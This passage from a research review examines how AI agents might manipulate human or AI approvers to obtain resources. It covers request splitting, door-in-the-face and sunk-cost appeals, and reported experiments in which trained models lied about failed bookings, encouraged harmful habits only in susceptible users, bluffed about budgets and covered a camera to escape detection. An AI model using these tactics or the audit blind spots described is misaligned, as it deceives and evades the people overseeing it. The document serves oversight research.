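An agent could also do the opposite and start with a request it expects the approver to refuse. People are more likely to grant a moderate request after refusing an extreme one, which is known as the door-in-the-face effect. In the original experiment, Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After everyone refused, the researchers asked them to join a group of young offenders on a single two-hour trip to the zoo. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who were asked only about the zoo trip. The researchers proposed that people treat the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return.

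This effect has replicated better. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment and got compliance rates similar to the original's. People who had turned down the extreme request agreed to the target request more often than people who heard only the target request, and more often than people who had first heard another request about as small as the target. The second comparison is the closest to splitting. The researchers report in SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* that they approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus.

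The average effect is still small, especially on what people then do. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) gives a correlation of 0.126 for saying yes and an insignificant 0.052 for following through. A newer meta-analysis with more comparisons, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), gives 0.14 and 0.08, both significant. The figure for following through is probably the better guide to resource requests, because clicking "approve" usually releases the money, whereas a student who agrees to go to the zoo can still fail to turn up. In the newer review, the effect on behaviour was also larger for requests for money than for requests to volunteer.

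There is little evidence on whether it works better to start with a smaller request or a larger one. In a small test in Hong Kong, Chan and Au (2011) tried to get second-grade children to do a 20-item arithmetic worksheet. Starting with a larger request persuaded 18 of 20 children, compared with 12 of 20 when starting with a smaller one. In groups this small, chance could produce that gap.

Training on approvals wouldn't necessarily teach an agent to ask for less. An agent that needs 100 units might learn to ask for 300, accept the refusal, and then ask for 100. The refusal would lower the agent's reward if it loses points for each one, but not if the reward counts only the units granted. A running total of grants would look normal, because the approver grants only 100 units. To notice the tactic, an auditor would also need a record of refused requests.

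The delay between requests might help to identify which technique a requester is using. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports that the door-in-the-face effect appeared only when the second request came soon after the first. An approver who made agents wait a day after a refusal might therefore remove most of the benefit of that technique, though the same wait after an approval could make a foot-in-the-door request more effective.

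### Raising the price after a yes

Someone using the low-ball technique gets agreement to a request and then makes the terms worse. A car dealer might settle on a price with a customer and then pretend to discover that the car has to cost $500 more. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 published studies and found that 53.7% of people agreed to the worse terms after first accepting the better ones, compared with 32.6% of people who heard only the worse terms.

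How much the cost rises seems to matter a great deal. Burger and Caputo describe a 1989 experiment by Wang, Brownstein and Katzev that is unusually similar to splitting a budget request. The researchers wanted $2 from each person for the American Cancer Society. They asked a control group for the whole $2 and three other groups for it in two parts, the second for a special cancer programme.

| First request | Second request | Gave the full $2 |
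|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | None | 26.3% |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | 10.8% |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | 18.9% |
| $1.50 | $0.50 | 40.5% |

Splitting the request helped only when most of the money came first. Each group had 37 or 38 people, too few for any of the three splits to differ from the control group by more than chance could explain. The trend across the splits is harder to attribute to chance (p-value of about 0.003). In the four other low-ball comparisons where the cost rose by at least half, the tactic gave no advantage, with 37% of people agreeing compared with 39% in the control groups.

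Burger and Caputo suggest two reasons why a big increase might fail. People may suspect a trick and resist it. They may also judge the new cost against the first one they heard, so a small increase seems reasonable but a large one doesn't.

On this evidence, five requests for 20 units would be a poor way to influence a person who remembers the earlier ones. The second request doubles the total, the third raises it by half, and only the last two raise it by a third or less. An agent that asked for 100 units and later asked for another 30 would be much closer to the split that worked. A low first estimate followed by a modest top-up may therefore be a greater danger with human approvers than a long series of equal requests.

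But the cancer donors had no approval threshold that a small request could stay under. The results also count only people who gave the full $2, whereas a reward for units granted would count partial gifts.

The low-ball effect also depends on who asks. Burger and Petty (1981) found that it shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the worse terms, which suggests that people feel committed to the person they said yes to. In 2003, Burger and Cornelius interrupted some people before they could answer the first request, and those people accepted the worse terms less often than people who had agreed aloud. An agent that spread its requests over several copies might avoid a running total of what it had asked for, but approvers might also feel less committed. Formal approval could strengthen their commitment, since it puts their agreement on record.

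### Appeals to money already spent

Escalation of commitment means continuing to fund a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the classic experiment. Business students played an executive who had to give $10 million in research money to one of two divisions of a company. Some made this choice themselves, while others learned that a previous executive had made it. After hearing how the chosen division had done since, they divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own chosen division had done badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

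Staw argued that people spend more to justify their own earlier decisions. If that's right, an appeal to prior investment works best on the approver who granted the earlier requests. Sending a top-up request to someone else would weaken the appeal, although the new approver would know less about the project.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of having already spent money. They asked people to imagine running an airline that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on developing a plane that radar can't detect. A competitor had just started selling a better one. 85% said they would spend the last $1 million to finish the plane. In a different group, who were told of no earlier investment, only 17% said they would spend $1 million on the same idea. In a field experiment, the researchers gave a discount to randomly chosen buyers of theatre season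 tickets. Buyers who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, but the difference faded in the second half.

The airline result is flawed evidence about the effect of past spending because the plane was also 90% finished. Garland (1990) varied the amount already spent in the same scenario and found that willingness to continue rose steadily with it, but the degree of completion rose too. Conlon and Garland (1993) then varied the two separately and found that completion affected willingness to continue, while the money spent had little effect. An agent might therefore be more likely to win human approval by reporting that a job is 80% done than by mentioning what it has cost. If the report is true, it could even be a good argument for continuing. But the agent also has a reason to exaggerate its progress, much as Cornelli and Yosha's entrepreneurs had.

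*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) combined about 35 years of such research and found more escalation when people had sunk costs, when they were personally responsible for the first decision, and when the project was close to completion. But these are averages over many laboratory scenarios, and some attempts to find the effect have failed. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reported seven comparisons, several about marketing decisions, with 365 people and found little sign of it. *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Friedman and colleagues, 2007) tested people in a computer game played for real money and found only small and inconsistent effects. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) also used real money, and their participants became less likely to continue a project when they had already put more into it.

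Experience may have the same effect. In a study by Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990), petroleum geologists considered whether to drill another well in a field where earlier ones had been dry. The more dry wells they had already paid for, the less willing they were to continue. Each dry well was also evidence against finding oil, and so a reason to stop, which fits McAfee and colleagues' argument about information. In Heath's experiments on budgets, however, some people were too strict and gave up on investments that were still worthwhile.

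The evidence that past spending sways people is strongest for imaginary decisions and weaker when people have their own money at stake or relevant experience. A manager who reviews an agent's request has relevant experience but usually isn't risking their own money, since the budget belongs to the organisation.

### When an AI does the asking

A small first request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one even without a human voice or face. Guéguen (2002) emailed students to ask for help saving a document in a particular format, and this made them more willing to fill in an online survey the same sender emailed later. Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2021) tested a customer service chatbot on 153 people and found that more of them agreed to give feedback if the chatbot had asked for something smaller first. Lee and Liang (2019) reported a foot-in-the-door effect with a humanoid robot.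 All of these requests were for a little of the person's time.

Much larger experiments have since tested modern language models. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models talked with people in the UK and tried to get them to sign a real petition. The models did not reveal that persuasion was the aim. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. One experiment, with 9,950 participants, compared eight strategies with a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

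Commitment escalation is the strategy closest to asking in small steps. The model had instructions to start from values that the person shared, draw out an intention to act, and finally get an explicit pledge, by which point signing would seem the consistent thing to do. This strategy raised petition signing by 20.6 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for facts about the issue, 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act, and 23.7 for a combined strategy that let the model choose freely among all the strategies.

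The step-by-step strategy worked, but hardly better than most of the others. With about 1,000 people per strategy, its lead of 4.4 points over plain facts is near the edge of what chance could produce. The steps were also only verbal. Nobody granted the model anything before the petition, and the conversation usually took a few minutes. An approver would be in a similar position if they agreed that a project is important, and then said that it should be properly funded, before the agent made its only request for resources. A log of requests and grants would not show those earlier steps.

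The petition strategies that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and across the eight strategies the two effects had no significant correlation. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An agent might similarly get a sympathetic manager to release money without changing the manager's opinion of the project. Asking managers afterwards whether the project is worthwhile would then reveal little about undue influence.

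A second set of experiments compared AI with professionals. In the donation study from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people talked by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

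The researchers had told the model to explain what a donation achieves, not to build up commitments. Yet on a 100-point scale, people rated the AI 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on items about commitment escalation, compared with 10.3 points higher for the strategy it had been told to use. The ratings can't establish that the model drifted into asking for commitments by itself, because people rated the AI higher on all seven strategies in the survey. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, this may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

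In the same paper's experiments on political opinions, the AI wrote 294 words per message and elite competitive debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters', its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. Requiring agents to write long justifications might therefore deter some requests but make the rest more persuasive. A short form with figures that the approver can check seems safer. The petition study is a reason for caution, though, because it found that facts were the least effective strategy for getting people to act.

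### From strangers to managers

Most people in these experiments were dealing with a stranger they never expected to meet again. A manager who sees the same agent every week can remember that it asked for more after each of its last three "final" requests, and can refuse the fourth. None of the experiments gave people that chance to learn. In the earlier calculation, this growing wariness made splitting a request much less successful than asking once. A two-request experiment can't show whether real managers become warier or more accommodating over months of requests, which is the most important thing to know.

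Managers may also comply for different reasons than the people in these experiments. Freedman and Fraser's explanation is that the first favour changes how people see themselves. Dolinski objects that people normally face several requests a day and grant only some of them, so a single favour for a stranger is only one of many choices that could affect their self-image. This objection is stronger for a manager who handles twenty requests in a morning. Refusing some requests is part of the job, so it should embarrass a manager less than someone asked at their front door. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* also reports that both the foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face effects require a prosocial topic. Unlike a charity appeal, a request for more compute probably doesn't qualify unless the manager thinks of it as helping a colleague.

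Other differences could make managers easier to influence. The petition signers gave their own names and the donors their own money, whereas a manager spends the organisation's money. Participants in the donation study focused on the conversation for about ten minutes because a researcher was paying them, but a busy approver may read a request for ten seconds. A manager can also come to trust a requester they work with, while the requesters in these experiments were strangers.

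The stakes were low throughout the AI studies, at most a few pounds or an email address. When the researchers offered the donors a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on giving from either the AI or the canvassers. An agent with weekly access to its approver wouldn't need the effect to last that long, because it could make its case again with each request. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

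## Experiments on AI systems that grant requests

In an organisation that runs many agents, the approver may itself be a language model. Unlike a human manager, a model can take last week's requests into account only if they appear in its context, the text it receives for the current decision. If each request arrives in a fresh context, earlier approvals can't raise the chance of another approval, and a suspicious pattern of requests can't lower it. The model then works like the approver in the earlier calculations, and an agent can gain by splitting a request if the model is stricter with large ones.

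Small first steps and past spending can influence a model only if its context includes that history. Researchers have supplied the history in several ways, and the results vary greatly by model and task.

### A model that funds a failing division

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials across four versions of Staw's investment experiment on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the first version, the model chose one of two company divisions for a $10 million investment, was told how that division had performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two. On average, it gave its chosen division $14.41 million after a success and $4.65 million after a failure. The students in Staw's experiment had given about $13 million after a failure. When a predecessor had made the first choice, the model gave the failing division $5.18 million,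 so being responsible for that choice slightly reduced the amount it gave.

In the second version, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment. After a failure, it backed the executive's plan to reinvest in 0 of 500 cases, but it also backed only 12.6% of plans to move money away from the failing division. After a success, it backed reinvestment in 5.6% of cases and a move to the other division in 85.8%, the reverse of how it had spent the money when it was in charge. Something other than past spending probably drove these answers, perhaps the wording of the plans or the way the researchers scored the replies, so the result of 0 in 500 is weak evidence that past spending doesn't sway the model.

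The last two versions seem to show heavy escalation. Two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. They escalated in 99.2% of runs when they decided as equals, and in 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. But every run involved a failed investment, so the results can't be compared with what the pairs would have done after a success. The published figures also conflict. The average share of money going to one division is identical to the escalation rate in each group, at 0.992 for the equals and 0.462 for the hierarchy. Because the groups are almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 0.73, but it is given as 0.487. The difference between equals and a hierarchy may be real, but someone would need to repeat the experiment to know.

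In the fourth version, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. The model put 68.95% of a $50 million budget into the division. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, but did not test the same decision without the personal pressures. The stock options gave the executive a selfish reason to fund the division, whatever the company had already spent, so the result may show that the model played a self-interested character well. It is still a reason not to give an approver a detailed persona with a stake in the projects it reviews.

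### Newer tests of past spending

Models are trained on descriptions of these experiments and their expected results, which makes any copy of a famous design hard to interpret. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) addressed this by testing gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on textbook and invented scenarios, with and without naming the experiment. In a conformity test, the model never went along with a group's wrong answer unless it was told that the test was a replication of the classic conformity experiment, in which case it did so 83.3% of the time.

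Past spending had almost no effect in any condition. Mentioning it changed the rate of continuing by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible effects in eight models. However, Bose's scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which an agent asking for more money won't include in its request.

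Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a task in which they had to notice for themselves that a path was failing. The agents answered questions by searching a small collection of invented documents. Some began with a record of ten search steps along a dead end, and others with an equally long record of irrelevant steps. The researchers then checked whether each agent ever switched to the productive route.

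The dead-end record made switching less likely in eight of the nine models. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, including 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-Next's switching rate fell much further, from 87% after the irrelevant record to 23.5% after the dead end. MiniMax M2.5 showed no effect. The two records had the same length and format, so context length can't explain the difference.

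This evidence is about agents that spend their own search effort, and an approver deciding on someone else's budget may behave differently. The instructions also told the agent to continue from where it had left off, which may have made the dead end seem worth pursuing. Still, the evidence suggests that a model may ignore past spending when someone tells it the prospects are poor, yet stay on a bad path when it has to judge the prospects itself.

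Xiao and Yu found no detectable difference between work described as the agent's own and the same work described as a previous assistant's. In Barkett and colleagues' first experiment, responsibility likewise barely changed the allocations. So sending a top-up request to a different copy of a model, unlike sending it to a different manager, may do little to weaken an appeal to prior investment if both copies read the same history. But an approver needs some history to notice that a large request has been split into smaller ones. A bare running total might be safer than a long account of the work so far, though these experiments didn't test that.

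Older results are also mixed. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), and escalation of commitment was among the weaker ones. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a fishing game that measures how long players stick with a goal they should abandon. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched goals more often than the game required, partly because its answers were erratic.

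Warning an approver about bias may not help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that prompts with such warnings made three older models slightly more prone to a group of judgement biases that includes sunk cost.

### First requests and first numbers

Evidence on whether a small first request makes a model more likely to grant a larger one is limited and contradictory. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked nine models for critical opinions that they often declined to give. All nine were less likely to give the opinion if they had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, with an average drop of about 18 points. This is the opposite of a foot-in-the-door effect, but the factual question was not a smaller version of the later request, in the way that a request for 20 units is a smaller version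 of a request for 100. By contrast, in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that principles of human persuasion made three models more compliant. Jordan reports that the most effective of these principles was getting an earlier small commitment.

Jordan's main experiment tested the door-in-the-face tactic, which raised compliance by 36.5 points on Claude Opus 5 but lowered it by 23 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models had complied at similar rates when asked directly. The gain also disappeared when the requests were for something usable, such as code or instructions. A grant of compute is more like code or instructions than like an opinion, so an agent probably couldn't rely on the tactic to get one. But the opposite effects on the two models are a good reason not to generalise from one approver to another.

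A number in the request may influence a model more than the history does. Malberg and colleagues tested anchoring by having the model play a manager who first considered whether to allocate more than an arbitrary percentage of a resource, and then chose an amount. On a scale from -1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.60 on this test and 0.12 on escalation of commitment. Bose found that a suggested number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of quantities it knew, but its estimates of invented quantities followed the suggestion almost exactly. Bose points out that following the suggestion can be sensible if it is the only information available.

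An approver with no independent idea of what resources a job needs has little reason to doubt a low first estimate, so it may be especially easy to persuade with a low estimate and a modest top-up later. The remedy is to give the approver records of what similar jobs have used.

### When one agent asks another for money

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on agents that ask other agents for money, a tournament of 1,049 games. In each game, a requester tried to raise money for a cause from a holder that had won $100 in a lottery. The holder had instructions to keep as much as possible, but could donate if that seemed reasonable. Each side had up to ten turns. All fifteen agents played both roles against all the others, so a statistical model can separate the requester's influence from the holder's.

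The holder's identity explained 47% of the variance in how much money changed hands, and the requester's identity explained 2%. Five agents account for much of this gap. Three gave away almost nothing as holders, and two that the researchers had trained to persuade gave away a lot. With all five excluded as holders and the two persuaders excluded as requesters, the figures were 22% and 4%. Requesters raised 19.8% of the money when they described one person in need and 22% when they described a group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

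Few holders gave in gradually. They gave nothing in 47% of games, everything in 11%, and more than half but not all in only 3%. The size of the first concession strongly predicted how much more they gave. Holders whose first concession was $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first concession was between $25 and $50.

Most holders that gave a little stopped well short of the full amount, which counts against a simple foot-in-the-door effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, refused only 27% of opening requests but gave away just $4.53 on average in the first turn and 10.8% of its money overall.

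But the holders chose the size of their first gifts, so this is only a correlation. A generous model will tend to give a lot both at first and later, even if the first gift doesn't affect later ones. A holder that has already given $50 also has less left to give. A small gift could still have made a stingy holder somewhat more willing to give than it would otherwise have been. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign requesters to ask first for $5 or $50 and play them against the same holder.

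Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant was always the one persuading and almost never declined anything. After this training, the share of its money the model gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%, although none of the training data was about granting requests. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on similar conversations that included refusals, so they can't be sure that the lack of refusals caused the change.

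The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate two holders that hardly ever gave anything. Its losses fell from 95% to 1%. They separately trained the same model as a requester on transcripts of successful fundraising, with extra weight on turns that won money, which is a crude form of approval-based reward. The share it raised from two holders absent from its training increased from 43.6% to 68%. An earlier run on fewer games had produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. The researchers measured how much money the requester raised, so the results don't show whether it learned to ask in smaller steps.

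They then played the trained and untrained versions of the small model against each other. The table gives the requester's share of the money.

| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained requester | 99.0% | 2.1% |

The trained holder kept all the money in 98% of its games. That is an excellent result in a game where every dollar given is a loss, but an approver that behaved this way would be useless, because an organisation wants good projects to be funded. A fair test would mix requests that deserve funding with requests that don't, and count both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Sadab and colleagues say that part of the holder's large share may come from how strictly each model follows the instruction to keep the money.

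The advice to test an agent in the role of holder still makes sense. Skill at raising money had almost no correlation with skill at keeping it, and holders' responses to about twenty opening requests ranked them nearly as well as full games did. An organisation worried about agents splitting a large request into smaller ones would need a longer test, since opening requests can't show how an approver handles the fifth request in a series.

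### How the approver shapes what the requester learns

If the approver largely determines which requests succeed, it also determines which behaviours training reinforces. Suppose an agent needs 100 units, splits its request in 10% of attempts, and earns a reward equal to the units granted. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each update multiplies a behaviour's probability by its average reward divided by the average over all attempts. With the threshold approver, splitting earns 100 and asking once earns 20 on average. The average over all attempts is 28, so a single update multiplies the rate of splitting by about 3.6, from 10% to about 36%.

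With an approver that grants everything, both ways of asking earn 100, so the rate stays at 10%. With an approver that refuses everything, neither earns anything, so training has nothing to reinforce. The untrained and trained holders in the table come close to these two extremes. An agent trained against either would have little reason to learn anything about the size of its requests. But if the reward counted approvals instead of units, training against the generous approver would favour making more requests.

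An approver that sometimes refuses requests, especially large ones, is therefore the most likely to teach agents to split their requests. A sensible organisation would also tend to build this kind of approver. It is unknown whether current models refuse large requests more often by default, because none of these experiments presented the same need to a model both as one request and as several.

The choice of approver matters just as much for the missing training experiment. If Jordan's results carry over to resources, an agent trained against a copy of Opus 5 might learn to open with an excessive request, while the same training against Gemini 3.1 Pro might discourage this. Researchers would need to train against several approvers, because an agent that never learned to split its requests with one could still learn to with another. They would also need to measure beforehand how each approver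 responds to request size and history.

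## Experiments that train models on approval or negotiation outcomes

Several experiments have trained language models on rewards that depend on another party's decision, such as a user's thumbs-up or a seller's agreement to a price. They are the closest evidence on whether an agent would learn to split its resource requests. The models learned to influence the other party effectively, sometimes by dishonest means. But none of the models could receive one grant and then request another, which affects what order of requests earns the most reward.

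### Learning to please users

In their 2024 experiment, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used a second language model to play its users and rate the conversations. Over several rounds, they trained the first model to produce more conversations like those rated especially high and fewer like those rated especially low.

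One setting involved booking flights and other tickets. The booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and they tended to give poor ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of booking. An agent whose approver can't see earlier grants has a similar opportunity to mislead, because the approver can't tell that the request leaves something out.

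In another setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use and rated encouragement highly. The model started encouraging the habit within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then repeated the training with only 2% of users susceptible in this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from background information, and it encouraged their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

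An agent could learn to split its requests only with certain approvers. Suppose it does so with managers who never check earlier grants, and they receive 2% of its requests. An auditor who read 50 requests at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these, so the agent could easily look honest. The auditor would do better to compare the agent's requests to different approvers.

Both remedies that Williams and colleagues tried backfired in some settings. The first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. But they improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was.

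The second remedy used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. A filter on resource requests might similarly remove requests that give a false total and keep those that give no total. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with monitors that penalise cheating during training.

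Reading an agent's reasoning might not reveal much about why it asks for resources in small steps. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in private before it answered, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. An agent that had learned to split its requests might similarly write that small requests help the approver manage risk.

The researchers got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these are weak by current standards. The simulated users were designed to be easy to exploit, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and caused little extra harm. So the experiment is weak evidence about a tactic that needs five requests to work. Newer work has used stronger models, longer exchanges and a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

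### Learning to bargain

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to haggle over products from a dataset of Amazon prices. The buyer knows its own budget $B$, and the seller knows its own cost $C$. If they agree on a price $P$, a program computes the buyer's reward as

$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

When the buyer's budget is higher than the seller's cost, the reward is the buyer's share of the money the two sides can gain from a deal. It is 1 if the buyer pays only the seller's cost and 0 if the buyer spends its whole budget. Ending without a deal also earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. Like an agent requesting compute, the buyer gains nothing unless the other side agrees.

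The buyer was a version of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and a fixed copy of the same model played the seller. The buyer could send up to six messages in each negotiation. Training ran for 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each, and the buyer went through four phases.

At first, the buyer opened with offers close to its full budget. Within 12 rounds it learned to open much lower, which brought prices down. Between rounds 12 and 20, it opened so low that sellers kept walking away. From round 20 to round 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals. In the second half of training it lowered them again but still reached a deal in about 90% of the negotiations where one was possible.

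Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion over several messages. They didn't test the same offers with plainer wording, so the buyer may also have become better at choosing how much to offer. The buyer's average reward on 128 products it hadn't seen in training rose from 0.013 to 0.766. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using high reasoning effort but no special training, earned 0.402 as a buyer.

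Training got the buyer past the deadlock in the second phase, but this doesn't show that it would get an agent past a stretch where a new tactic fails. The buyer's reward only levelled off during the deadlock, because a few excellent prices made up for the lost deals. With the threshold approver, an agent rewarded only for finished projects would see its reward fall sharply on the way from one request to four.

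One of the published negotiations is over a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered $50, then revealed that its maximum was $56 and paid that amount. After training, it offered $10, then $25, then $30, and bought the cologne at that price, which works out to a reward of 0.79.

The trained buyer said with its last offer that it could "go no higher", although it had another $26 to spend. It had just noted in its private reasoning that $35 was within its budget. The reward depends only on the price, so a false statement that works is rewarded as much as a true one. Such bluffing is normal in haggling, but an approver should be able to rely on what an agent says it needs. A reward based only on approvals would give the agent no reason to be more truthful than this buyer.

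The buyer's $10 opening may have come partly from its instructions. They included a sample reply, meant to show the format, in which a buyer says it is tight on budget and offers $10 for an apple. The trained buyer opened by offering $10 for the cologne and said it was really tight on budget. The untrained buyer had the same instructions but opened at $50, so training did change the behaviour, but it may have done so by reinforcing the sample line. A developer who puts a small sample request in an agent's instructions might give it a starting point for splitting its requests.

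The buyer also learned to keep to a hard budget limit. It exceeded the limit in about 10% of test negotiations before training and 0.1% afterwards, because training had deducted a full point for every offer over budget. When the seller's cost was above the budget and no good deal was possible, the buyer mostly learned not to make a deal.

### Why repeated grants may favour the opposite order

The trained buyer started with an extreme demand and then made concessions, so each offer was better for the seller than the one before. An agent that starts with a small request does the reverse and keeps asking the approver for more. In a resource request, the closest equivalent to the buyer's strategy is the door-in-the-face tactic.

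A single sale rewards an extreme opening because each offer replaces the last and the first acceptance ends the negotiation. A buyer who opens at $50 can't later pay $30 if the seller has already accepted. But grants of compute add up. An agent that gets 20 units keeps them and can ask for more, so a small first request doesn't have to limit the total.

Suppose an agent needs 100 units from an approver who grants any request of up to 50 units, regardless of earlier requests. The agent doesn't know the limit. If it can receive only one grant, starting high and coming down works well. It asks for 100, then 75, then 50, and receives 50. If it had started with 25, it would have received only 25.

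If the agent can come back after each grant, it can ask for 25 units, then 50, then 25, and get everything it needs without being refused. If it instead started at 100 and worked down, it would be refused twice before receiving two grants of 50, and its first request would reveal that it wants 100 units. Working up from a small request lets the agent collect units while it learns what the approver will accept.

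The advantage disappears if the approver applies the 50-unit limit to the running total, because the agent then gets 50 units in all whether its requests start small or large. Without a running total, an agent might still start with a large request if refusals carry no penalty, because a refusal also helps it find the limit. Approvers may react differently to an excessive first request, as the models in Jordan's experiments did.

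So the bargaining experiment supports the claim that training on outcomes can teach a model which order of offers gets better results. It doesn't show that an agent asking for resources would learn to start small. Researchers could test this with a fairly small change to the experiment, by letting the requester return after each grant and basing the reward on the total it collects, which a program could still compute.

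### Whether the tactics work on new approvers

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that an organisation would get limited protection from training an agent with one approver and deploying it with another. They tested the trained buyer against GPT-5.4, which it had not trained against, and against the Qwen seller from training with new instructions to beg, insult or stubbornly refuse. The table gives the buyer's average reward.

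| Seller | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, as in training | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, begging | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, insulting | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, unyielding | −0.37 | 0.12 |

The GPT-5.4 result may be too high. Liu and colleagues give the same figure, 0.408, for the average reward and for the buyer's share of the gains in completed deals, even though a quarter of the negotiations that could have ended in a deal did not. If 0.408 is the share in completed deals, the average reward is at most about 0.31. That would still be well above the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller.

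What the buyer learned in training thus also worked on a model from a different developer, though only about half as well. The requester that Sadab and colleagues trained on successful fundraising also did better against two holders it wasn't trained against. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others. For example, a model carried what it had learned from one kind of user request into a different kind of conversation.

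All of these new counterparts were language models, and an agent that had learned to influence one might fail with a human manager who remembers last month's requests. The weak result against the unyielding seller also suggests that a strict approver can remove most of the benefit, though an approver that refused nearly everything would be useless.

### Removing the payoff from early requests

Myopic training removes the payoff from a request that an agent makes only to ease later ones. By itself, it would also discourage worthwhile pilots, because their benefits come later. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a second part to the reward, so that the agent maximises

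$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^I+r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for an action, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what happens next.

An overseer could score the earlier request for a 20-unit pilot highly in advance, because the pilot would show whether the project deserved more. A request for one unit, too small to do anything useful with, would not get a high score, even if it made the approver more likely to grant the next 99. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce both requests if both led to larger grants.

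The simplest of the MONA experiments is structured much like the one-unit request. A simulated agent earns a point for each block it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the game when it detects a block going in. The agent can cover the camera with one of the two blocks and then push both into the hole. Agents whose training gave them credit for rewards many steps later learned to cover the camera, but the myopic agent didn't, because covering it earns nothing by itself.

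A second experiment is closer to an agent writing a request. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

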